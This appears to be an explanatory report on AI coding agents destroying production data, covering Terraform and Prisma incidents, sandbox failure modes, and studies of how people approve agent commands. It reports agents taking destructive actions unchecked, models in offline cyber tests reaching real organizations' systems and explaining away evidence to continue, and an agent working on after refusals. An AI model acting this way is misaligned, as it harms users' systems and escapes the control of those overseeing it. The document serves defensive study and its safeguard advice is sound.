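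With no state file, Terraform began creating everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. While Claude was doing this, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which described the production platform.

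Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account, and restored it about 24 hours later.

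Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. By Grigorev's account, that mistake left Terraform's record incomplete, which only produced duplicates that would have been easy to clean up. The deletion happened only after the old state file arrived halfway through the cleanup, and Terraform's record then included resources that should have been kept.

The last mistake was believing that the state file covered only the duplicates. `terraform state list` prints the name of everything in the file, which would have included the production database. `terraform destroy` also normally prints what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline includes an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, reports that he was also running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission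 prompts.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so it no longer depends on which computer he uses. He blames himself more than Claude for the deletion. That seems at least partly fair, but Claude had just unpacked the old state file and was also in a good position to check its contents.

### A production database in place of a test copy

Prisma is a tool for managing the structure of a database. Developers record each change in a file called a migration. To compare those migrations with the structure a project needs, Prisma may use a shadow database, a disposable one in which it replays every migration from the beginning. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but many hosting companies don't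 allow that, in which case the developer has to supply the address of one.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website, hosted on Supabase, and left it to repair the database's structure. On 28 July 2026, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address in the option `--shadow-database-url`, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

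*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) lists users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools among the losses. Prisma began to rebuild the tables from the project's migrations, but those were out of date. They didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so these two weren't recreated even as empty tables. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

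All of this comes from the developer's own report. Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one, which is the obvious explanation. The agent may also have assumed from the name that the `diff` command only compares things. In either case, looking at the contents of the supposed shadow database would have exposed the error, because a database meant to be emptied shouldn't contain real users and reviews.

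Will Madden, who wrote the Prisma article and leads the company's engineering team, argues that deletions like this are failures of tools more than of agents. He has a new version to promote, but he has a point, because a command that sounds harmless but can empty a database without confirmation is dangerous for people too. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It also stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure, and a migration won't run if the marker doesn't match the expected version.

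Madden says this stops a migration pointed at the wrong database. It should catch many such mistakes, but a staging copy and a production database with the same structure would presumably carry the same marker, so the migration would run on either. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command.

### How to check the target

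An agent can run most of these checks as easily as a person can, and they add very little time. For a deletion in Bash, a few lines deal with empty variables, misleading paths and links:

```
target=$(realpath -e -- "${CACHE_DIR:?}") || exit 1
case "$target" in
  /var/www/app/tmp/?*) ;;
  *) echo "Refusing to clear $target"; exit 1 ;;
esac
find "$target" -xdev -mindepth 1 -delete
```

**A script can stop when a variable is empty.** `CACHE_DIR` should hold the path of the cache folder. Writing it as `${CACHE_DIR:?}` makes the shell report an error and stop the script if the variable is empty or missing. In the Mythic Society command, writing `${1:?}` in place of `$1` would have stopped the deletion even with the wrong quotes, because the outer shell's own first argument was empty.

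A variable can also hold the wrong value, which a check for empty variables can't catch. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a deletion that followed a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program used the same name for different things.

`realpath` follows every link to find the folder's true location. The `case` lines let the script delete only in one approved place and block everything else, including the home folder and the root of the disk. This catches wrong values as well as empty ones. It only works if somebody has decided in advance where deletions may happen, which is easy for a cache and harder for a request like "free up some space".

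A script that deletes files should remove links without following them. `find` with `-delete` removes a symbolic link without touching its target, and adding `-xdev` keeps it from entering another disk mounted inside the folder. `rm` has a similar option, `--one-file-system`, which would probably have protected the Mythic Society's Windows drives. On Windows, a script needs its own test for junctions and should check every subfolder, because resolving only the top folder's path wouldn't have revealed the 614 junctions further down.

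Before running a command, it helps to print the account and database name, but a good check prints something that differs between the test system and the live one. The command `aws sts get-caller-identity` shows which Amazon cloud account a session is using, but Grigorev's new website and his course platform shared an account, so this check wouldn't have helped him. Supabase normally names the database `postgres` in every project, so a check there needs to print the project's identifier. If the next command will empty a database, it's also worth printing the number of rows in each table.

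The check should come right before the command, because the state can change between the two, as it did when Claude unpacked the old Terraform folder. Terraform can guard against this by saving a deletion plan to a file and later carrying out exactly that plan. It rejects the file if the state has changed since the plan was saved.

An agent usually inherits whatever variables and files are already in place, so it should start in a clean environment. In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, an agent was working in a secondary copy of a project. The copy contained a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and addresses. This one held the address of the production database, and the agent's Prisma command picked it up automatically. According to Wisp, the command would have gone to a harmless local database if the file hadn't been there. Opening a new terminal window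 wouldn't have helped, because the address was in the project folder. A clean environment therefore also requires a fresh copy of the project with only test settings.

**Keeping production credentials out of the session** is the most reliable of these measures, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to run a check. If an agent has no password for the production database, a wrong address produces only an error message. The agent also shouldn't be able to find the password elsewhere on the computer, as the PocketOS agent found its token. If an agent needs to look at live data, a read-only credential is usually enough.

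The drawback is that somebody else has to make the changes to production. Claude can help Grigorev prepare a Terraform plan, but he now reads it and runs the commands himself. Madden describes a service, still in preparation in July 2026, that would hold the production password and run migrations on request, after making a backup. This would save the manual work, but somebody would still have to decide which requests the service should accept.

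## How a sandbox works, and how ordinary mistakes leave it off

An agent without the production password can't damage the production database by mistake. A sandbox offers similar protection for files and network connections, and it works even if nobody has checked the command. But a missing package or a setting saved in the wrong file can leave the sandbox off while the developer believes it is on.

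### How a sandbox starts

Suppose the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and the agent runs `make clean`. A mistake in the project's cleanup script makes it try to delete a folder outside the project. The details below come from Anthropic's sandboxing guide as it stood in December 2026, which covers versions up to 2.1.285.

Claude Code first builds a policy, which lists what the command may read, write and connect to. It combines entries from the developer's own settings files, the project's and any that an employer manages. By default, a command can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any other folders the developer has added to the session. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords, so a developer who wants to protect those has to list them.

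Claude Code then starts a new process under this policy. On Linux, a process usually starts a program by making a copy of itself, and the copy then replaces itself with the new program. A sandbox tool can apply its limits between these two steps. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe how their Linux sandbox does this. The copy gives up most of its access, waits until the parent process is ready to supervise it, and only then loads the command, so the command never runs without the limits.

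From then on, the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the policy. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a connection, and the kernel checks each request against the limits on that process. `make` starts a shell, the shell starts `rm`, and each new process inherits the limits of the one that started it. When `rm` tries to delete the folder outside the project, it gets an error such as "Read-only file system", and the folder stays in place even though nobody read the script.

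Limiting network access requires a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox, relays connections and checks the name of each site against a list of allowed sites. On Linux, Claude Code gives the command a private network with no route to the outside, so the command can only connect through the proxy. On macOS, the operating system normally blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The list starts empty, and the first connection to a new site normally needs approval from the developer or, in auto mode, from the automated reviewer. If the developer has chosen the mode that skips permission prompts, though, commands can connect to any site that the settings don't block.

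Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Its reasons mostly concern attackers, but both limits are needed against accidents too. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a single network call, so limits on local files would not have stopped it.

### Shared kernels and small virtual machines

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock all rely on the host computer's kernel, which Docker's ordinary containers also share. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks requests against a written profile. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, gives a process its own view of the disk, in which some folders are read-only or missing. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process permanently give up access to files and network ports. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

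A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel, which makes it harder for a hostile program to exploit a bug in the host's kernel. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it compares. However, a microVM takes longer to start than lighter sandboxes such as Sandlock and bubblewrap. Wang and Zheng, who are promoting their own tool, Sandlock, put its startup at about 6 milliseconds, compared with 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for the microVM Firecracker and 300 for Docker. Delays like these could add up if every short command needed a new sandbox, but a developer who runs the whole session in one virtual machine waits only once.

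The folders a command can reach matter more for accidents than the kernel does, because a mistaken `rm` can do damage without a kernel bug. The Mythic Society deletion reached the Windows drives even though WSL2 is a virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent in a microVM can likewise delete the project if the developer has shared the project folder with it.

A virtual machine has the practical advantage of usually starting nearly empty. The developer's home folder, saved passwords and other projects aren't inside unless somebody adds them. The whole harness can also run inside it, so the harness's file tools are confined too.

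### Off by default, or unable to start

When a sandbox is missing, it's probably most often because nobody turned it on. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer runs `/sandbox` or changes a setting. Choosing a mode in the `/sandbox` menu turns it on only for the current project, so a developer who later opens a different project might have no sandbox there. To turn it on everywhere, the developer has to change their user settings.

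Even then, the sandbox may not start. On Linux it needs bubblewrap and socat, which relays network traffic to the proxy. If either is missing, or if the platform is unsupported, as native Windows is, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. A team could therefore turn on the sandbox in a shared project's settings and protect everyone with a Mac, while a colleague using PowerShell on Windows gets no protection.

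A safeguard that lets work continue when it can't start is said to fail open. One that stops the work instead fails closed. Anthropic's guide explains how an organization can make Claude Code fail closed with settings like these:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable` set to true, Claude Code exits at startup if a package is missing or the platform is unsupported. The last setting stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. The `/sandbox` menu calls this "Strict sandbox mode", but on its own it has no effect if the sandbox never started.

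Failing open can be reasonable, because a missing package would otherwise stop a developer from working. In Manual mode, commands that run without a sandbox should also go back to the usual permission prompts, so the developer still has a safeguard. Failing open is much harder to justify when the developer has chosen to skip prompts, since little is left to catch a mistake. Anthropic says developers should skip prompts only when all of Claude Code runs inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

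Claude Code checks for the packages only at startup. A developer who installs the missing bubblewrap package during a session has to restart Claude Code before it detects bubblewrap.

Having the package isn't always enough either. On Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, the default security policy since version 24.04 has prevented bubblewrap from creating the isolated environment it needs. Anthropic's guide gives a command that checks for this restriction and a fix that lifts it for bubblewrap alone.

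Anthropic publishes a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that puts all of Claude Code inside the boundary. If its default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, using strict built-in limits, so Anthropic warns users not to assume their own settings loaded just because it started without errors. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files only once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads later in the session.

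### Commands that run outside a working sandbox

The sandbox's limits don't apply to programs that were already running, or to helpers that the harness starts separately. In Claude Code, these helpers include hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in a session) and local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools such as access to a database. Both run with the developer's full rights. An agent with such a database tool may be able to delete records even though its shell commands can't reach the network.

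The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's own file and web tools either, so a developer who uses its settings to stop commands from reading a folder also needs a permission rule to keep the file-reading tool out of it.

The `docker` command mostly sends requests to a background service, which does the work with its own permissions. These requests don't work from inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests excluding the necessary Docker commands, which then run outside it. An exclusion for `docker *` covers everything Docker can do, including deleting the volume that holds a database. `docker compose *` is narrower, but those commands follow instructions in a project file that the agent can edit. Excluding a project script carries the same risk, because the agent may have changed the script since the developer last read it.

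The tools that people exclude from the sandbox can also be the ones that do the most damage. Most database clients ignore the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to a site that the developer has allowed. On a Mac, `terraform` may fail its security checks inside the sandbox. In its troubleshooting advice, Anthropic suggests excluding both, although its database example also requires a person to approve each run. A developer could therefore have a working sandbox and still run `terraform destroy` outside it.

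Saved permissions can have a similar effect. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, and in Manual mode the developer normally gets a prompt first. But if an allow rule matches the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A developer who once chose "Yes, and don't ask again" for a `curl` command may not have expected that choice to let it run outside the sandbox. A rule that always requires a prompt before an unsandboxed retry prevents this, because it takes precedence over the allow rule.

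A saved rule that lets Claude fetch pages from a website also lets sandboxed commands connect to that site, and those commands may be able to send data as well as read it.

A sandbox can also be partly off. Claude Code has a setting that removes the file limits but keeps the network limits, for people who mainly want to control where commands connect. Commands still count as sandboxed, so by default they still run without prompts. An agent could then delete files anywhere the developer's account allows, possibly without a prompt.

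Someone else's settings can also weaken the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could turn unsandboxed retries back on for a developer who had turned them off in their own settings.

### Paths that change meaning

Suppose a developer wants commands to read the current project but nothing else in the home folder. Two lines in the sandbox's file settings will do it:

```
"denyRead": ["~/"],
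"allowRead": ["."]
```

In the project's settings file, `.` means the project folder, and the rule works as intended. In the developer's own settings file in `~/.claude`, `.` means `~/.claude`, so commands can't read the project. This mistake makes the sandbox too strict, so it does no direct harm, but a developer whose builds keep failing may well turn the sandbox off.

A leading slash can cause the opposite problem. In the sandbox settings, `/secrets` means a folder at the top of the disk, but in Claude Code's permission rules for reading and editing files, it means a folder inside the project. If a developer moves a rule from the permission settings to the sandbox settings without changing the path, the sandbox will protect a folder that probably doesn't exist and leave the real one readable.

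Claude Code can also keep sandboxed commands from reading a password in a file. On Linux, commands see a placeholder instead, and the proxy puts in the real password when it sends a request to an approved site. The developer can write a pattern that identifies the password in the file. If the pattern matches nothing, perhaps because the file's format has changed, Claude Code by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable. The developer can choose to have it block the file instead.

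### How Codex differs

Codex turns on its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that if macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command "instead of silently running it unsandboxed".

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox when first installed | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Working directory, added folders and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders |
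| Network access | New sites normally need approval | Off until the user allows it |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |
| If the sandbox can't start or enforce the policy | Runs commands without it by default | Refuses on macOS; on Linux, warns about missing support, tries a fallback and refuses policies it can't enforce |

Codex also keeps the project's `.git` folder read-only, according to OpenAI. A mistaken deletion inside the workspace should therefore leave the committed history intact, but the agent presumably needs approval to make a commit. Claude Code's sandbox protects only parts of the `.git` folder.

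Developers can still weaken Codex's sandbox by accident. OpenAI is replacing its older sandbox settings with permission profiles, but the two don't combine. If any settings file that Codex loads still contains the old `sandbox_mode` line, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile the developer chose. Turning on network access can also allow more than the developer intended, because commands can then connect anywhere unless the developer also sets rules for particular sites.

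Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. OpenAI suggests turning it off there and relying on the container for isolation, which is sensible if the container is properly set up. But a developer who then runs the same launch command on a laptop has no container, no sandbox and possibly no permission prompts. OpenAI's internal managed settings allow only the two modes that keep the sandbox on.

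Sandlock fails closed as well. When it starts, it checks whether the Linux kernel can enforce the full policy, and refuses to run if not. It needs Linux 6.12 or later, so a developer with an older server would learn of the problem at startup and have to upgrade or find another sandbox.

### Why people leave sandboxes off

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never tried one.

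These figures are only a rough guide. The survey was an informal online form, and Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so the share in the wider population is probably much lower. Prasakis was developing a sandbox at the time and wrote most of the answer choices, which may have influenced what people reported.

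Some respondents may not have known whether they had a sandbox. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used one considered their agent's built-in sandboxing sufficient. Any of the seven who used Codex with its default settings probably did have a sandbox, but any who used Claude Code, as 59 of the 68 agent users did, may have been relying on one that was off.

Most of the people who had never used a sandbox (21 of 35) said they had never considered one. Eleven didn't know of any good options, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight disliked having to set everything up from scratch, eight had trouble with network connections, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

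Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project that runs agents in Claude Code's sandbox, describes how sandboxes break ordinary work in ways that look like unrelated bugs, which can make setup frustrating. When a developer tries to sign a commit, for example, git may report that there is no private key when the sandbox has actually blocked the program that holds it. A test that starts a local server may report that the address is already in use. Podman, a container tool similar to Docker, can show an empty list of virtual machines while one is running. An agent that relied on that list might try to create another machine.

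Many of these problems have narrow fixes. Magpie suggests giving the sandbox access to one public key file so that git can sign a commit, and warns against opening the whole folder, which also contains private keys. Finding the right file can take a while, though, and turning the sandbox off is much quicker.

One reason to persevere with a sandbox is that it can replace many permission prompts. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use. This is probably less of an incentive now, because auto mode removes most prompts without a sandbox.

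Turning a sandbox off can cause problems too. *Shell Tool Injects 30+ Sandbox Cache Environment Variables Even with required_permissions*, a Cursor user's report from early 2026, describes commands that still had more than 30 of the sandbox's environment variables after the sandbox was disabled. The variables pointed build tools to temporary caches, so every build started from scratch. A reply on Cursor's forum acknowledged the problem. Anyone who had used those variables to check whether the sandbox was on would have wrongly concluded that it was, even though the file and network limits were gone.

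### An open connection that nobody knew about

Even an AI company can wrongly believe that its sandbox is cut off from the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. The tests asked the models to break into fictional systems in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open without either knowing. While trying to complete the exercises, the models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

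Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. It looked at 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second. The review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. At least one environment had therefore been open for about six months before anyone noticed.

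Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July, it described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told they were offline, and their written reasoning suggested they believed it. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

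By then, its researchers had rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did little to change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. An internal research model did stop when it realized that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

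Both explanations can be right. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But without that isolation, too much depended on the models' judgment, which turned out to be poor.

The models had been told to attack something and ran without the safeguards in the public versions, so their conduct is weak evidence of how an agent would behave while fixing a bug. The setup mistake is more relevant to ordinary work. Telling an agent that it is working in staging doesn't prevent it from reaching production, and if the statement is wrong, the agent may use it to explain away signs that the system is live.

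Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single safeguard, the configuration of the environment. It has since asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to several checks, which it also follows itself:

- Testers verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the environment can connect only to the model's own service.
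- They confirm that the task is possible, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be wrong.
- A monitor watches each run as it happens. If the agent goes outside the agreed limits, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

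Anthropic also reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found more configuration mistakes that models had used, although none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

### How to test a sandbox

The simplest way to test a sandbox is to try two things from inside it that should fail. This script tries to create a file in the home folder and connect to a website:

```
#!/bin/sh
status=0
if probe=$(mktemp "$HOME/sandbox-probe.XXXXXX" 2>/dev/null); then
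  rm -- "$probe"
  echo "Could write to $HOME"
  status=1
fi
if curl -fs --max-time 5 -o /dev/null https://example.com; then
  echo "Could reach example.com"
  status=1
fi
exit $status
```

In a working sandbox, the script should print nothing and return zero. It's worth running it in an ordinary terminal first, where it should print both messages. If it doesn't, something other than the sandbox is stopping the write or the connection, such as a lost internet connection or a missing copy of `curl`, and the test can't show whether the sandbox works. If the policy deliberately allows the folder or website the script uses, the script needs a different one.

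In Claude Code, the developer should ask the agent to run the script, because hooks and commands that the developer types after `!` usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude asks for permission to connect or to retry outside the sandbox, the developer should refuse. In auto mode, the automated reviewer might approve the connection, so it's better to test a site that the settings explicitly block.

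The sandbox runtime can run the test before the agent starts:

```
srt ./check-sandbox.sh && srt claude
```

The `&&` means that Claude Code starts only if the script returns zero. If the script writes the file or makes the connection, or if the runtime can't start, the launch stops. For Codex, `codex sandbox linux ./check-sandbox.sh` runs the same test on Linux, and there are similar commands for macOS and Windows. The test should use the same permission profile as the real session.

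The script checks only one folder and one website, and it doesn't cover excluded commands or helpers that run outside the sandbox. A team mainly worried about production could replace `example.com` with the address of a production web service. The test should run at every launch, because a software update or an edited settings file can change the sandbox between sessions.

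## What people catch when they approve commands one at a time

Some commands have to run outside the sandbox, and a sandbox can't stop a command from deleting the project inside it. In both cases, a permission prompt may be the last chance to prevent an accident, but most people seem to notice very little in the few seconds before they click.

### What a good approval requires

Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. To judge whether to approve it, a developer has to know what task the agent is working on and why the command is part of it. This is easy two minutes after assigning the task, but much harder an hour later, or when the command comes from a subagent whose instructions the developer has never read.

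The developer also has to predict what the command will do on this computer at this moment. As with `make clean`, the prompt doesn't show what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the `setup.py` example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect on their files clear. A few cases involved both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, which gives the person very little information for the decision.

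Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that approving a command differs from reviewing code. A code reviewer examines a change that already exists and can come back to it later. Someone approving a command has to predict its effects before it runs, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never show up in the code.

Dangerous commands are also rare, so the developer has to stay alert through many harmless ones. And the developer has to be free to refuse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. This person felt that the agent had found a way around the refusals.

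A person may think about a command before approving it and still miss what it will affect. Alexey Grigorev knew what he wanted, thought about `terraform destroy` before letting it run, and could have refused, but he didn't realize that the state file now described his production platform.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

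The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
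| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands that the automated reviewer, auto mode, let through would have helped very little in this experiment. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If people and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of the same commands were probably hard for both to recognize.

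The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic used this study to justify a change to its own product. Zhu and Cai warn that companies' tests of their own systems often lack independent replication, complete denominators and fair comparisons, and all three are concerns here. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the actions that auto mode's rules already describe, the automated reviewer had an advantage. The announcement also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

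The testers had nothing at stake, whereas most developers would presumably look harder at a command that could delete their own work, and they would know the project better. But in some ways dangerous commands were easier to catch in the experiment than in real life. The testers knew they were in a study, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while nothing in the text of Grigorev's command showed that it would delete production.

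The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because part of it could reflect differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each tester the dangerous prompt, and testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 before it appeared.

Even so, the main result is hard to explain away. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% catch rate is only about two percentage points either way. If developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve about 59%. Showing people a clearly dangerous command evidently doesn't ensure that they will refuse it.

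Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This fits the experiment, but flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

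Some evidence also comes from outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, including reading bank activity to help with a travel budget, went beyond the day's goals. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

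When participants in the study wrote rules in advance, the rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back. The tasks were everyday ones, and it is easier to excuse an agent for reading a bank statement than for wiping a disk, so the findings apply more to overeager help than to destructive commands.

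### What approval rates and settings show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't show it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of prompts. Many of the 3% that users reject may be harmless commands they don't want.

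When Claude presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole approach in ordinary language. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't directly measure attention. But it does suggest that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they can see something they object to.

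The settings people choose are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, although it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only those with a rule. An interpreter rule is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or call a cloud provider.

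A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, a quarter of them would run without a prompt. If people caught 13.6% of the rest, they would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands, and allow rules would lower that share further.

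These settings do not necessarily reflect considered preferences. Salerno and colleagues argue that people may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a system that learns from those approvals could grant permissions they never wanted to give. People may also save allow rules for the same reasons.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Developers may do better than hired testers, since they know their projects and have to live with the results. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers and found that they keep control of agents through planning and close supervision. But Wu and colleagues, who surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, suggest that this control may not extend beyond the code.

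In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the seven types of action in the survey, developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review.

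Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

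Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

It is often reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely, and the survey didn't ask about allow rules. All of this evidence is also self-reported by developers, which probably makes them look more careful than they are. In Salerno and colleagues' own survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had the same habits, many more of them should have refused a clearly dangerous command.

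Most oversight seems to happen before and after commands run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers, about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. They tended to give agents small tasks, which left less to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

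When reviewing the result, they took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often work for code, but they work less well for commands, because reviewers can't tell from a sensible plan to "remove the duplicates" which state file Terraform will use.

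Records of real sessions also show that most corrections come late. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns but objected to its work after about 46%. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. The developers were early adopters, and a language model identified the objections, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. These users were clearly paying attention, but they mostly intervened after the agent had finished its turn, when it is too late to stop a deletion, though a faulty function can still be fixed.

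People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data from February 2026, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

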